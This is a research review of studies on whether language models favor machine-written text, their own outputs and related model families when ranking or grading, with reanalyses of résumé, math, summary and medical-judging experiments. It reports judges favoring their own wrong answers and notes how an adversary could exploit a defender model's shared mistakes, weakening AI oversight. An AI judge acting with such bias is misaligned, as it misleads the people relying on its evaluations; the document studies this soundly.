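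*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) found that a retriever's preference for machine text can come from its training. Before it was trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with labeled answers, a retriever called Contriever favored human text on both of Dai and colleagues' collections, by 19.9% and 17.7% at the top rank. After that training, it favored machine text by 25.5% and 22.6%. Training on human-written Wikipedia passages instead raised its preference for human text to 96.4%, while training on machine-written versions of those passages produced a 49.7% preference for machine text.

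Training on MS MARCO clearly changes how strongly a retriever favors machine text. Xion and Nejdl write that it consistently shifts rankings toward machine text, but their results are mixed. After the training, seven of eight combinations of retriever and collection favored machine text at the top rank. In three of the eight, however, the retriever had started with an extreme preference for machine text, and the training moved it back toward human text.

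They also tested perplexity directly by checking whether, in each pair of matching passages, the retriever gave the higher score to the passage it found more predictable. If perplexity drove the ranking, this should happen well over half the time. It happened about half the time or less, and 42.2% of the time for Contriever on scientific abstracts. To measure perplexity, though, they had to reattach BERT's word-predicting layer to a retriever that had since been trained for another task, so the values may be inaccurate. Wang and colleagues can't rely much on this objection, because their proof assumes that the layer still fits after training.

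*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that retrievers can learn this preference from their training labels. The study tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on labeled search results favored machine text on every collection, though not always by a significant margin, and the other eight gave mixed results. In MS MARCO, a labeled search dataset, passages marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever can therefore learn to associate these traits with relevance, and then favor machine text it has never seen.

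To test this, Huang and colleagues changed only the wrong answers used in training. Many wrong answers normally come from the general collection, where the prose is less polished. When the researchers instead drew all of them from passages that were right answers to other queries, polish no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from −1 (all of the top five places go to machine text) to 1 (all go to human text), the average preference for machine text shrank from −0.097 to −0.023. Retrieval also got worse, and the researchers caution that changing the wrong answers changes how hard the training is. They describe the labels as a plausible contributor to source bias, not its only cause.

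Huang and colleagues found little sign that perplexity by itself drives rankings. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, its correlation with retrieval scores was between −0.033 and −0.021, which accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.8, but the two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared average scores for rewrites of the same documents, while Huang and colleagues compared passages on many subjects, where subject matters far more than polish. Low perplexity looks like one visible trait of a style that retrievers learn to score highly.

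Something similar could happen in chatbots. Developers train them partly on answers that people or other models have marked as better. If those answers also tend to be more polished, a chatbot could learn to treat polish as a sign of quality, even when choosing between products such as kettles. The retrieval experiments make this plausible, but they don't test it.

### Length and structure

Machine-written and human-written texts often differ in length, and length affects judgments. Wataoka and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the known biases of model judges. Laurito and colleagues limited the length of the models' abstracts for this reason.

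Length probably isn't the main cause of the preference in the search experiments. Llama 2's rewrites were shorter than the originals, which might have helped them, but ChatGPT's rewrites of the scientific abstracts were slightly longer and neural retrievers still ranked them higher. When Huang and colleagues made the machine passages longer than the human ones, the five retrievers trained on labeled results still preferred the machine passages, though the size of the preference changed.

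Researchers have paid less attention to structure. A model writing a pitch for a kettle from a feature list may go through the features in order, while a human seller may start with why she is selling it. A selector looking for a specific feature would find it faster in the model's pitch, which would be convenient but has nothing to do with the kettle's quality.

### Signs of who the author is

The last possible explanation is social prejudice. Laurito and colleagues suspect that models rate human prose lower when it shows signs of a marginalized author. They cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and colleagues on covertly racist decisions that AI systems make about people based on their dialect.

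This can't easily explain source bias in search, because scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages are edited prose with few such signs, and retrievers trained on labeled results still favor the rewrites. It more plausibly explains the preference in product listings, where sellers write in their own way and the gap between models and people was largest. If the penalty fell on only some human authors, an average over all of them would hide it.

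### Whether "bias" is the right word

Much of the disagreement over the word "bias" comes from asking who is harmed. Wang and colleagues use the term but note that not all biases are harmful. A reader loses nothing if a rewritten passage has the same content as the original, and may benefit if the rewrite is more coherent, but the original author loses readers and perhaps the incentive to write.

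Wang and colleagues also explain how a reasonable signal can become a bias. Predictable prose may once have correlated somewhat with relevance, since coherent documents are both easier to predict and more useful. But models tend to choose likely words, while people don't write with perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) in mind, so machine text can score far better on this signal than its content warrants. The researchers cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They suggest that search engines should ignore differences in perplexity below some threshold.

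A model choosing between texts can fairly be called biased if it gives style more weight than its task justifies, whether or not it recognizes that a machine wrote the text. This is close to Yu's position that models overfit to a style, and it doesn't require models to favor other AI systems as such. The evidence for this kind of bias is reasonably good for products but doubtful for papers, where some of the models' preference may be a sensible response to clearer abstracts.

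### An experiment that would separate the causes

Laurito and colleagues propose measuring the stylistic differences between their texts, looking inside the models for the concepts that drive the choice, and altering those concepts to see whether the choice changes. These are good proposals, but fully separating the effects of machine authorship, low perplexity and orderly structure also requires different texts, because these features tend to occur together in the existing ones.

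The experiment would start with one fixed list of facts per product, which every pitch must include. Some pitches would come from models at low temperature and some at high temperature, giving machine text that is predictable and machine text that isn't. Professional copywriters would write others without a model's help, and the researchers would pick out the ones that the selector happens to find predictable. All pitches would have about the same length, and each pair would appear in both orders. The researchers could then estimate

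log-odds of choosing the first pitch = α + b₁ × (difference in author) + b₂ × (difference in log perplexity) + b₃ × (difference in human rating),

where α is the pull of first place, the author is coded 1 for a model and 0 for a person, and the human ratings come from a large panel that doesn't know the authors.

If b₃ is large and the other coefficients are small, the models mostly respond to quality that people also see. If b₂ is large and negative, familiarity matters whoever wrote the text. If b₁ stays large, the models are responding to something else about machine prose. To check for social prejudice, an editor would prepare second versions of some human pitches, removing signs of dialect or a foreign first language but keeping the facts. The researchers would then measure how much b₁ falls.

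Researchers could test whether training creates the preference with an experiment modeled on Huang and colleagues' work. They would train two copies of the same model to choose between answers, one on data in which the better answers are also more polished and one on data in which polish and quality are unrelated. If only the first copy then prefers machine-written kettle pitches, the training data is a cause.

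For the perplexity part of the experiment, researchers need to see the selector's word probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. For those, they could use an open model's perplexity instead. Huang and colleagues found that machine text had lower perplexity than human text under both a Llama and a Qwen model, so which open model they use may not matter much for this comparison.

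## Do models favor their own text?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own output beyond any general preference for machine-written text. It matters most in grading, because developers use models to score other models and to select training data, and a grader that favors its own answers would bias both. Researchers first reported a large effect, and much of the later work has tried to determine how much of it was due to the way it was measured.

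### Does recognition cause preference?

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by a person or another model, and asked separately which was better and which it had written. *Self-recognition* is the ability to answer the second question correctly, which requires only that a model can detect some regularity in its own prose. A model can prefer its own text without recognizing it.

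GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the other two models. GPT-4 was less reliable when it saw one summary at a time and had to say whether it was the author. It tended to say no to every summary, including its own.

To test whether self-recognition causes self-preference, the researchers used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Both exceeded 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them. The researchers also checked whether training had improved the summaries, which would justify the preference, but models comparing new summaries with old ones chose the new ones only 46% of the time on average. To see whether any extra training would have the same effect, the researchers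 trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels. Those copies showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference.

Panickssery and colleagues concede that a correlation doesn't prove the causal claim, and that proof would need tools for looking inside models that didn't exist yet. The recognition and preference questions also have the same form, with two summaries and a one-digit answer, so a model trained to pick its own summary for one question may do the same for the other. Training also made the models more confident in general, which pushes both scores away from 50% together. The experiment shows that training can link recognition and preference. It remains open whether a model without this training prefers its own text *because* it recognizes it, and Żatuchin cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across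 ten models.

### Résumés

In the résumé experiment mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues tested self-preference in a practical setting, hiring. They started with 2,484 anonymized résumés that job seekers had written before language models were widely used, and kept 2,245 after cleaning. They changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Each of nine models read the rest of the résumé and wrote a new summary, within a length limit based on the human ones. The same model then chose the stronger of the human summary and its own, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

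Xu and colleagues define bias as the difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(chosen, if the judge wrote it) − P(chosen, if someone else did).

The judge has to pick one of the two summaries, so a bias of b means that it picks its own in (1 + b)/2 of cases. With a bias of 82%, it picks its own 91 times out of 100. The researchers sometimes describe this as "82% more likely", which understates the preference, since 91 to 9 is about ten to one.

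Eight of the nine models favored their own summaries over the human ones, with raw biases between 26% and 98%. Some of this bias could reflect better writing, so the researchers fitted a regression that controls for each summary's length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The five largest models still showed biases of 67% to 82%, with GPT-4o the highest. Mistral 7B showed 28%, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 about 12%, and the 1-billion-parameter version none. The researchers also had 18 people compare summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when these annotators judged the human one better.

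That is strong evidence that models undervalue human-written résumés, but it doesn't show self-preference, because GPT-4o might have liked a DeepSeek summary just as much. Comparing one model's summary with another's is a better test. The raw results of those comparisons, converted into shares, are below.

| Judge | Chose its own over DeepSeek-V3's | Chose its own over GPT-4o's | Chose its own over Llama 3.3 70B's |
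| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 64.0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 50.8% | – |

All three judges leaned toward DeepSeek's summaries, and GPT-4o favored them over its own by a wider margin than DeepSeek favored its own. If DeepSeek wrote the best summaries, GPT-4o the next best and Llama the weakest, and if Llama chose almost at random when judging, nearly the whole table would look the same without any self-preference.

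After the regression, DeepSeek still favored its own summaries, with a bias of 12% against GPT-4o's and 15.5% against Llama's. GPT-4o had no strong preference for its own summaries over Llama's and still favored DeepSeek's over its own, while Llama showed little preference either way. With the annotators' verdicts as the standard, no model's self-preference was statistically significant, but the human sample was too small to settle much. Llama's estimated bias against GPT-4o, for example, was 13%, with a margin from −22% to 47%. The results support, for DeepSeek at most, the abstract's claim that models also consistently prefer their own résumés to those of other models. In a second version of the experiment, models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one. DeepSeek again favored its own summaries, and this time Llama also favored its own over GPT-4o's.

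To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates entered a pool twice, once with the human summary and once with the judge's, and the judge picked four of the ten résumés. The versions with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting and the smallest in those such as agriculture. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage for applicants who use the same model as the employer, but the rival résumés were all human-written, so the result doesn't show that an applicant who used a different model would have done worse.

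Researchers tried two remedies for the preference for machine summaries over human ones. One told the judge to assess only the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote it. The other had the judge vote in a panel with the two smallest Llama models, which have little or no such preference.

| Judge | Bias at first | With the instruction | With the panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
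| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The panel looks better, but adding two voters who flipped coins would halve any judge's bias. The judge's choice stands unless both vote against it, which happens a quarter of the time, so a share of 91% becomes 0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25, or 70.5%, and the bias drops from 82% to 41%. Random voters would weaken a well-founded preference for a stronger candidate just as much, so an employer using such a panel would have to check that it can still tell good résumés from bad ones. The instruction doesn't have that drawback, but it worked well only for Llama. Its success doesn't show that self-recognition caused the bias, because the instruction mentions humans and AI, not the judge's own work.

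### When the judge's own answer is right

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. These have correct answers, so researchers can work out how often a judge should prefer its own answer, which they can't do with résumés. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families completed the tasks and then compared their answers with those of seven other models, from a very small Llama up to GPT-4o.

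Models that solved more problems also favored their own answers more, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three kinds of task. Their preference was usually justified. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was right and the judge chose its own, Qwen2.5 72B was correct 97% of the time and the largest Llama models about 95%. On facts and code, these large models were correct 81% to 89% of the time.

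But when Qwen2.5 72B's own answer was wrong and the other one was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on math and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models did this more than weaker ones. The two results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. For example, a judge might have the right answer in 960 of 1,000 pairs where only one answer is right. If it picks its own answer in 900 of those 960 pairs and in 34 of the other 40, then 96% of its choices of its own answer are correct, but it has also chosen its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

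Chen and colleagues call the second pattern harmful self-preference, and found that it shrinks when the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A model that gets a problem wrong may find the wrong answer convincing no matter who wrote it, so authorship may not cause the pattern, despite the name.

### The same mistake from another model

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested that possibility. For each question that a judge had answered worse than a reference model, they looked for other models that had also done worse than the reference. They asked the judge to compare its own bad answer with the reference, and then each of the other bad answers with the same reference. The measure of self-preference is the difference:

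Δ = P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks another model's bad answer).

On the 20 math problems that Qwen2.5 72B got wrong, it gave its own answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers about 34%. Only the 20-point difference can count as favoring itself. (Chen and colleagues counted verdicts instead of averaging probabilities, so their 86% isn't comparable with the 54.1%.) The researchers repeated this for 16 models on nine datasets, covering the designs of four earlier papers, and the results varied.

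| Judge | Task | Support for its own bad answer | Left after subtracting the control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Math | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Math | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Factual questions | 33.9% | −5.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The last row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 18 to 23 points below zero on the two news collections, meaning they gave their own inferior summaries less support than those of other models. The rerun covers only cases where the judge's own summary was worse, so it doesn't overturn everything in the 2024 paper, but it removes the part of its result that would count as unearned favor.

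Later papers summarize the overall result in different ways, partly because the abstract is easy to misread. It reports that 51% of the earlier examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6%" of the total self-preference, which reads as if most of the effect had survived. The introduction and conclusion make clear that the judge's difficulty with the question accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and 10.4% exceeds the control. Chae and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that almost 90% of self-preference is an artifact, and Żatuchin cites it for the claim that about half the reported cases survive. Both are right, because the first figure is about the size of the effect and the second is about how many results pass a significance test.

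The 89.6% reduction is also an average of very unequal cases. On the math problems, seven of the eleven judges ended with a bias below zero, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and pulls the average up. Qwen2.5 72B kept more than a third of its bias, compared with the average of about a tenth.

The control could fail if the other models' wrong answers were more obviously wrong than the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and then using only models of similar accuracy. The results agreed with the main ones but were less precise. They also retested Chen and colleagues' proposed remedy of having the judge reason first. With the control in place, it helped some models and made the Qwen models worse.

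The part that the control removes can still do harm. A judge that can't tell a wrong answer from a right one makes the same mistake whoever supplies the answer, so an adversary could exploit that mistake without having anything in common with the judge.

### Judges that mark themselves down

All the judges in the comparison with Chen and colleagues' tasks were open models from 2024. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, most of them newer, on 100 everyday requests such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25, so that judges would have little reason to prefer one answer for its quality. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same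 answer both times. The researchers then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine disfavored them, and three were close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229. The mean over all 20 is about +0.017, so an experiment that pooled these judges would find almost no self-preference, even though several of them strongly favor or disfavor their own answers.

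The baseline corrects for position bias but not for general tastes in style, although Yang and colleagues describe it as removing both. When a judge consistently prefers one of two answers by other models, either answer could have been the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. It doesn't measure whether answers like LongCat's appeal to judges in general. If all 20 judges liked LongCat's answers more than the scores warranted, LongCat would register as self-preferring, and a model with a plain style whose answers every judge marked down would register as self-critical. Ruling this out requires checking how the other judges evaluated the same answers.

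Chae and colleagues did this in the blind half of their experiment, whose judges include some of the newest models in any of these studies. They also removed writing style as a factor by having each of ten models choose, 30 times, the 20 most useful ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences. All ten judges then rated all 300 selections without being told which model had made them. The selections weren't fully anonymous, though, since a simple classifier could identify the model behind one 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

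Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher than the others'. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points on the seven-point scale and GPT-5.5 by 0.86, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high ratings, so Kimi was largely right about them. To separate the two, Chae and colleagues fitted a model of the form

score = base + β × (own selection) + judge's severity + selector's quality + quality of this selection.

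With all ten judges, β was +0.181. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores, so their ratings were nearly useless for telling selections apart. Without those two, β fell to +0.003, with a margin of about ±0.06. Because dropping judges can bias the result, the researchers also refitted the model to all ten with a separate β for each judge. The average β was again not significantly different from zero, though it varied considerably between judges.

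This design couldn't have detected self-preference if it works through familiar wording (low perplexity, for example), because every judge saw the same 200 sentences. But the result does count against the broader idea that a model favors whatever its own judgment produced.

### Is there an own-model premium in the choice of products, papers and films?

Laurito and colleagues' experiment includes the prose that Chae and colleagues removed. It also has what Yang and colleagues' baseline lacks, because the same five models wrote all the machine pitches and chose between them and the human ones. For each kind of item, the results form a five-by-five grid, with a row for each writer and a column for each selector. The five diagonal cells show how often a model chose its own pitch over the human one, and the other 20 show how often it chose another model's. Żatuchin used these grids to test whether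 the diagonal values are higher than expected.

He treats each cell as a sum:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ × [i = j] + error.

Here yᵢⱼ is the share of choices in which selector j chose writer i's pitch, μ is the overall level, aᵢ is the general appeal of writer i, and bⱼ is selector j's general liking for machine text. The bracket is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so γ is the extra preference for one's own model. In a full grid, the best estimate of γ is the mean of the diagonal cells minus the mean of the others. A writer's appeal cancels out of this difference. GPT-4's pitches are popular with every selector, but GPT-4 has one diagonal cell and four others, like every other writer, so its popularity raises both means equally. A selector's general liking for machine text cancels out in the same way.

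For products, the diagonal mean is 0.788 and the off-diagonal mean is 0.775, so the premium is 0.013, or 1.3 share points.

To test whether chance could produce a premium that large, Żatuchin shuffled the labels. If it makes no difference who wrote a pitch, it shouldn't matter which selector counts as each writer's "own". Five selectors can be matched with five writers in 120 ways, and he computed the premium for each. For products, 29 of the 120 premiums were at least as large as the one from the true matching, which gives a p-value of 0.24.

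| Items | Diagonal mean | Off-diagonal mean | Premium | Relabelings with at least as large a premium | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 29 of 120 | 0.24 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 89 of 120 | 0.74 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 8 of 120 | 0.07 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | 17 of 120 | 0.14 |

The pooled premium is 0.019 (95% interval −0.008 to 0.046). A writer's own model was the selector that chose its text most often in only 4 of the 15 rows.

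To check whether the test found no premium only because it was too weak to detect one, Żatuchin added premiums of known size to the fitted grids, along with realistic noise, and reran it. The test would detect a pooled premium of 0.05 in 97% of cases, and the smallest it would detect in 80% of cases is 0.034. Below about three share points, the design can't distinguish a small premium from none. The 80% threshold is 0.045 for products alone and rises to 0.085 for films because the film cells are much noisier. For comparison, the gap between models and people on GPT-4's product pitches was over 40 points for every selector.

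Żatuchin rightly rejects a regression that treats each of the 21,828 valid choices as independent evidence and reaches the opposite conclusion, with a pooled premium 3.9 standard errors above zero. The cells vary about four times as much as they would if the choices were independent, so thousands of choices in a few erratic cells provide much less evidence than their number suggests. The disagreement also matters less than it seems, because the regression's estimate amounts to only about three percentage points when the typical share is 70%.

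Position bias could also have hidden a model's preference for its own text. Llama chose its own product pitches 19.5 points less often than it chose other models', but it decided an unusually large share of those comparisons by position. On the products where order made no difference, it favored its own by 1.9 points. Position data allow this check for only four rows of the grids, and the average difference across those rows was slightly negative with or without this correction for position bias.

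Żatuchin's test does find a premium in one published grid, from a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The premium is 0.148, with the smallest p-value possible with 24 relabelings. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question repeats what the model would have answered anyway, so the model may prefer its own passage because it agrees with the answer. This is similar to the case of the judge that sticks with its wrong answer to a math problem.

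Żatuchin discloses that the question bears on the business of his brand-measurement company, Rankfor.AI, and asks readers to weigh his analysis with that in mind. If all models have the same taste, a firm can write one text for all of them, but if each model prefers its own prose, a text tuned for one is at a disadvantage with the others. The original researchers published the counts, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. The limits of the data are a bigger concern than his business interest. The models are old, and the data cover only one selection prompt per kind of item. Every pair also included a human-written text, so no selector ever compared its own pitch directly with another model's.

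### What survives

There is only weak evidence that models generally prefer their own descriptions to those written by other models. The five models Laurito and colleagues tested probably favor their own text by no more than about four percentage points, if at all, which is small next to their shared preference for machine-written product pitches. The hiring study doesn't change this conclusion, since its large effects come from comparisons with human text, and its comparisons between models mostly reflect which summaries all the judges liked.

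Particular models may still favor their own text. DeepSeek did in the résumé comparisons, and its later version V3.2 did in Yang and colleagues' test, though neither result fully rules out that DeepSeek's writing appeals to judges in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should test that model for self-preference rather than rely on an average across models, and should compare its verdicts with other judges' verdicts on the same texts.

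Some strong models favor their own wrong answers, and this is the best-supported form of self-preference that remains. After Roytburg and colleagues' control, the preference is still around 20 points for the largest Qwen and Llama models on factual questions, though those figures are based on 50 to 60 questions per judge. A model doesn't need to recognize its own text to show this preference, because reasoning that once led it to a wrong answer may well convince it again.

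This means that an adversary gains little by having a defender AI's own model write a sales pitch instead of another good model. It may gain more when the defender has to check a claim or a piece of code, because an adversary running on the same model can produce mistakes that the defender would have made itself, which the defender is least likely to catch.

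## Favor toward related models, and reliance on one model family

A model related to the defender's might make nearly as many of the same mistakes as a copy would, because related models learn from much of the same data and sometimes from each other.

Two models share a *lineage* if the same developer made both, if they were built from the same base model, or if one was trained on text the other generated. These ties can link a model to more than one company. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, was built from Meta's Llama and trained on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, so it shares a lineage with models from both companies, though neither built it.

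### Similar models get better marks

Developers rarely disclose everything they trained a model on, which makes lineage hard to trace from outside. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models are from their answers instead. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

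κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

To get the observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products, then average over all questions. Chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. When every question has m options, it is

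chance = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models put on the right option. Suppose two models agree 75% of the time on four-option questions. If both have an a of 0.8, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653, and κ is 0.28. If both have an a of 0.5, chance agreement is only 0.333 and κ is 0.63. Weak models that agree this often must be making many of the same mistakes.

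Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard exam questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of 9 judges. The judges then marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key. The more similar a model was to a judge, the more of its answers that judge tended to mark right, with an average correlation of 0.84.

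Much of the correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the marks it receives comes from accuracy, since better models resemble these judges more and also deserve better marks. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation falls to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remains significant for all nine. This favor can distort rankings. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B.

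Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge without an answer key relies mostly on its own beliefs, so it gives a model credit for mistakes they share, whether or not it prefers that model's writing. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the pattern this explanation predicts when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't reward a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

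### Judges that never grade themselves

Goel and colleagues' correlation pools related and unrelated models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of model family in *Who Judges Matters*. A judge from each of four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw text it had written.

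Comparing different judges on the same answers is a more reliable way to detect favoritism than comparing one judge's support for its own model family with its support for others. Awuni and colleagues show that the second method mostly measures the quality of the answers. By that method, the Qwen judge had a 16-point bias and the Yi judge looked impartial, but Qwen's answers were the best in the panel and Yi's were the worst.

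| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Awuni and colleagues computed the lifts before rounding. Yi's judge, which had looked impartial, favors its own family as much as Qwen's judge favors its own. The average lift is 6.7 points, and it remained after corrections for answer length, similarity of style and estimated quality. It also remained after a correction for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons, though those verdicts came from only two annotators, who agreed on two thirds of the items they labeled.

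The true lift could be larger than 6.7 points, because Awuni and colleagues count a pair as a tie when the judge reverses its choice after the order changes, which hides any family favor in that pair. Judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Indecision can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its favorite with probability p each time, regardless of order, reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most half. The Gemma judge was mostly choosing by position. The lift is 21 points on pairs where the judge was consistent, but those pairs come disproportionately from the steadier judges, so 21 isn't a better estimate than 6.7.

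Awuni and colleagues also recorded how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, judges gave each token a probability of about 0.50 in answers from related models and 0.25 in answers from unrelated ones. Adding predictability to their regression shrank the coefficient for family by 61%. This fits the explanation that models favor machine-written text because it is familiar, since text from related models would be the most familiar. But the result is a correlation, as they stress, and good answers may be both more predictable and better liked. They measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

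All four families date from 2024, and the prompts were open-ended requests without a right answer. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, looked at a setting with stricter standards. Five models answered 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards, and nine models marked the answers correct or incorrect. For each answer, the researchers compared a relative's mark with the average mark from unrelated models. In five of six pairings the relative was more generous, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked Gemini 2.5 Flash down by 6.2 points. (They treat Gemini and Gemma as separate families, although Google makes both.)

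This comparison holds the answer fixed but not how strictly each evaluator grades, so the gap of 4 to 11.5 points may partly reflect general leniency. The researchers could have corrected for this using the scores each evaluator gave to unrelated models, which they collected but didn't use for this purpose. They also had physicians' verdicts on the same answers, which would have shown whether the higher scores from related evaluators were mistaken.

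Rankings avoid the problem because a judge can't put every answer first. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked the same answers. This own-model effect is much clearer than the one in Laurito and colleagues' product pitches, perhaps because a model that makes a medical claim in its answer also judges that claim to be correct. The physician review isn't finished, so nobody yet knows which judges were right.

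Judges also placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't by itself show favor toward a sibling. If every judge counts equally, though, the two averages together are enough for an estimate. Let o be the advantage an answer gets from its author and s the advantage it gets from its author's sibling, both relative to the six judges from other families. The family figure averages the two, and the own-model figure compares the author with seven judges, one of whom is the sibling:

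(o + s)/2 = 1.27 and o − s/7 = 1.22.

Solving gives o ≈ 1.39 and s ≈ 1.16. By this estimate, a sibling model favors an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it does. Most of a model's apparent preference for its own answers would then be a preference for its family's answers, or would reflect the family's shared view of good medical advice.

Judges don't always favor models from their own family. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) reports that a GPT judge and a Claude judge ranked the same five systems in the same order on its benchmark. On questions that asked for a summary of a project stage, the GPT judge scored Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 18.2 points above an agent running on a GPT model, a bigger lead than the Claude judge gave it. On the other judged task, the judge only had to decide whether a reported change matched a reference answer. A reference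 leaves less room for a judge's own beliefs and tastes, which may be why the two judges agreed.

### One pair of relatives

Laurito and colleagues' data include one pair of models from the same developer, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In his test of those data for own-model favor, Żatuchin also estimated whether each of the two chose the other's pitches over human ones more often than their general preferences would predict. If anything, they did so slightly less often, by 1.2 share points for products, 1.6 for papers and 3.9 for films, or 2.2 overall.

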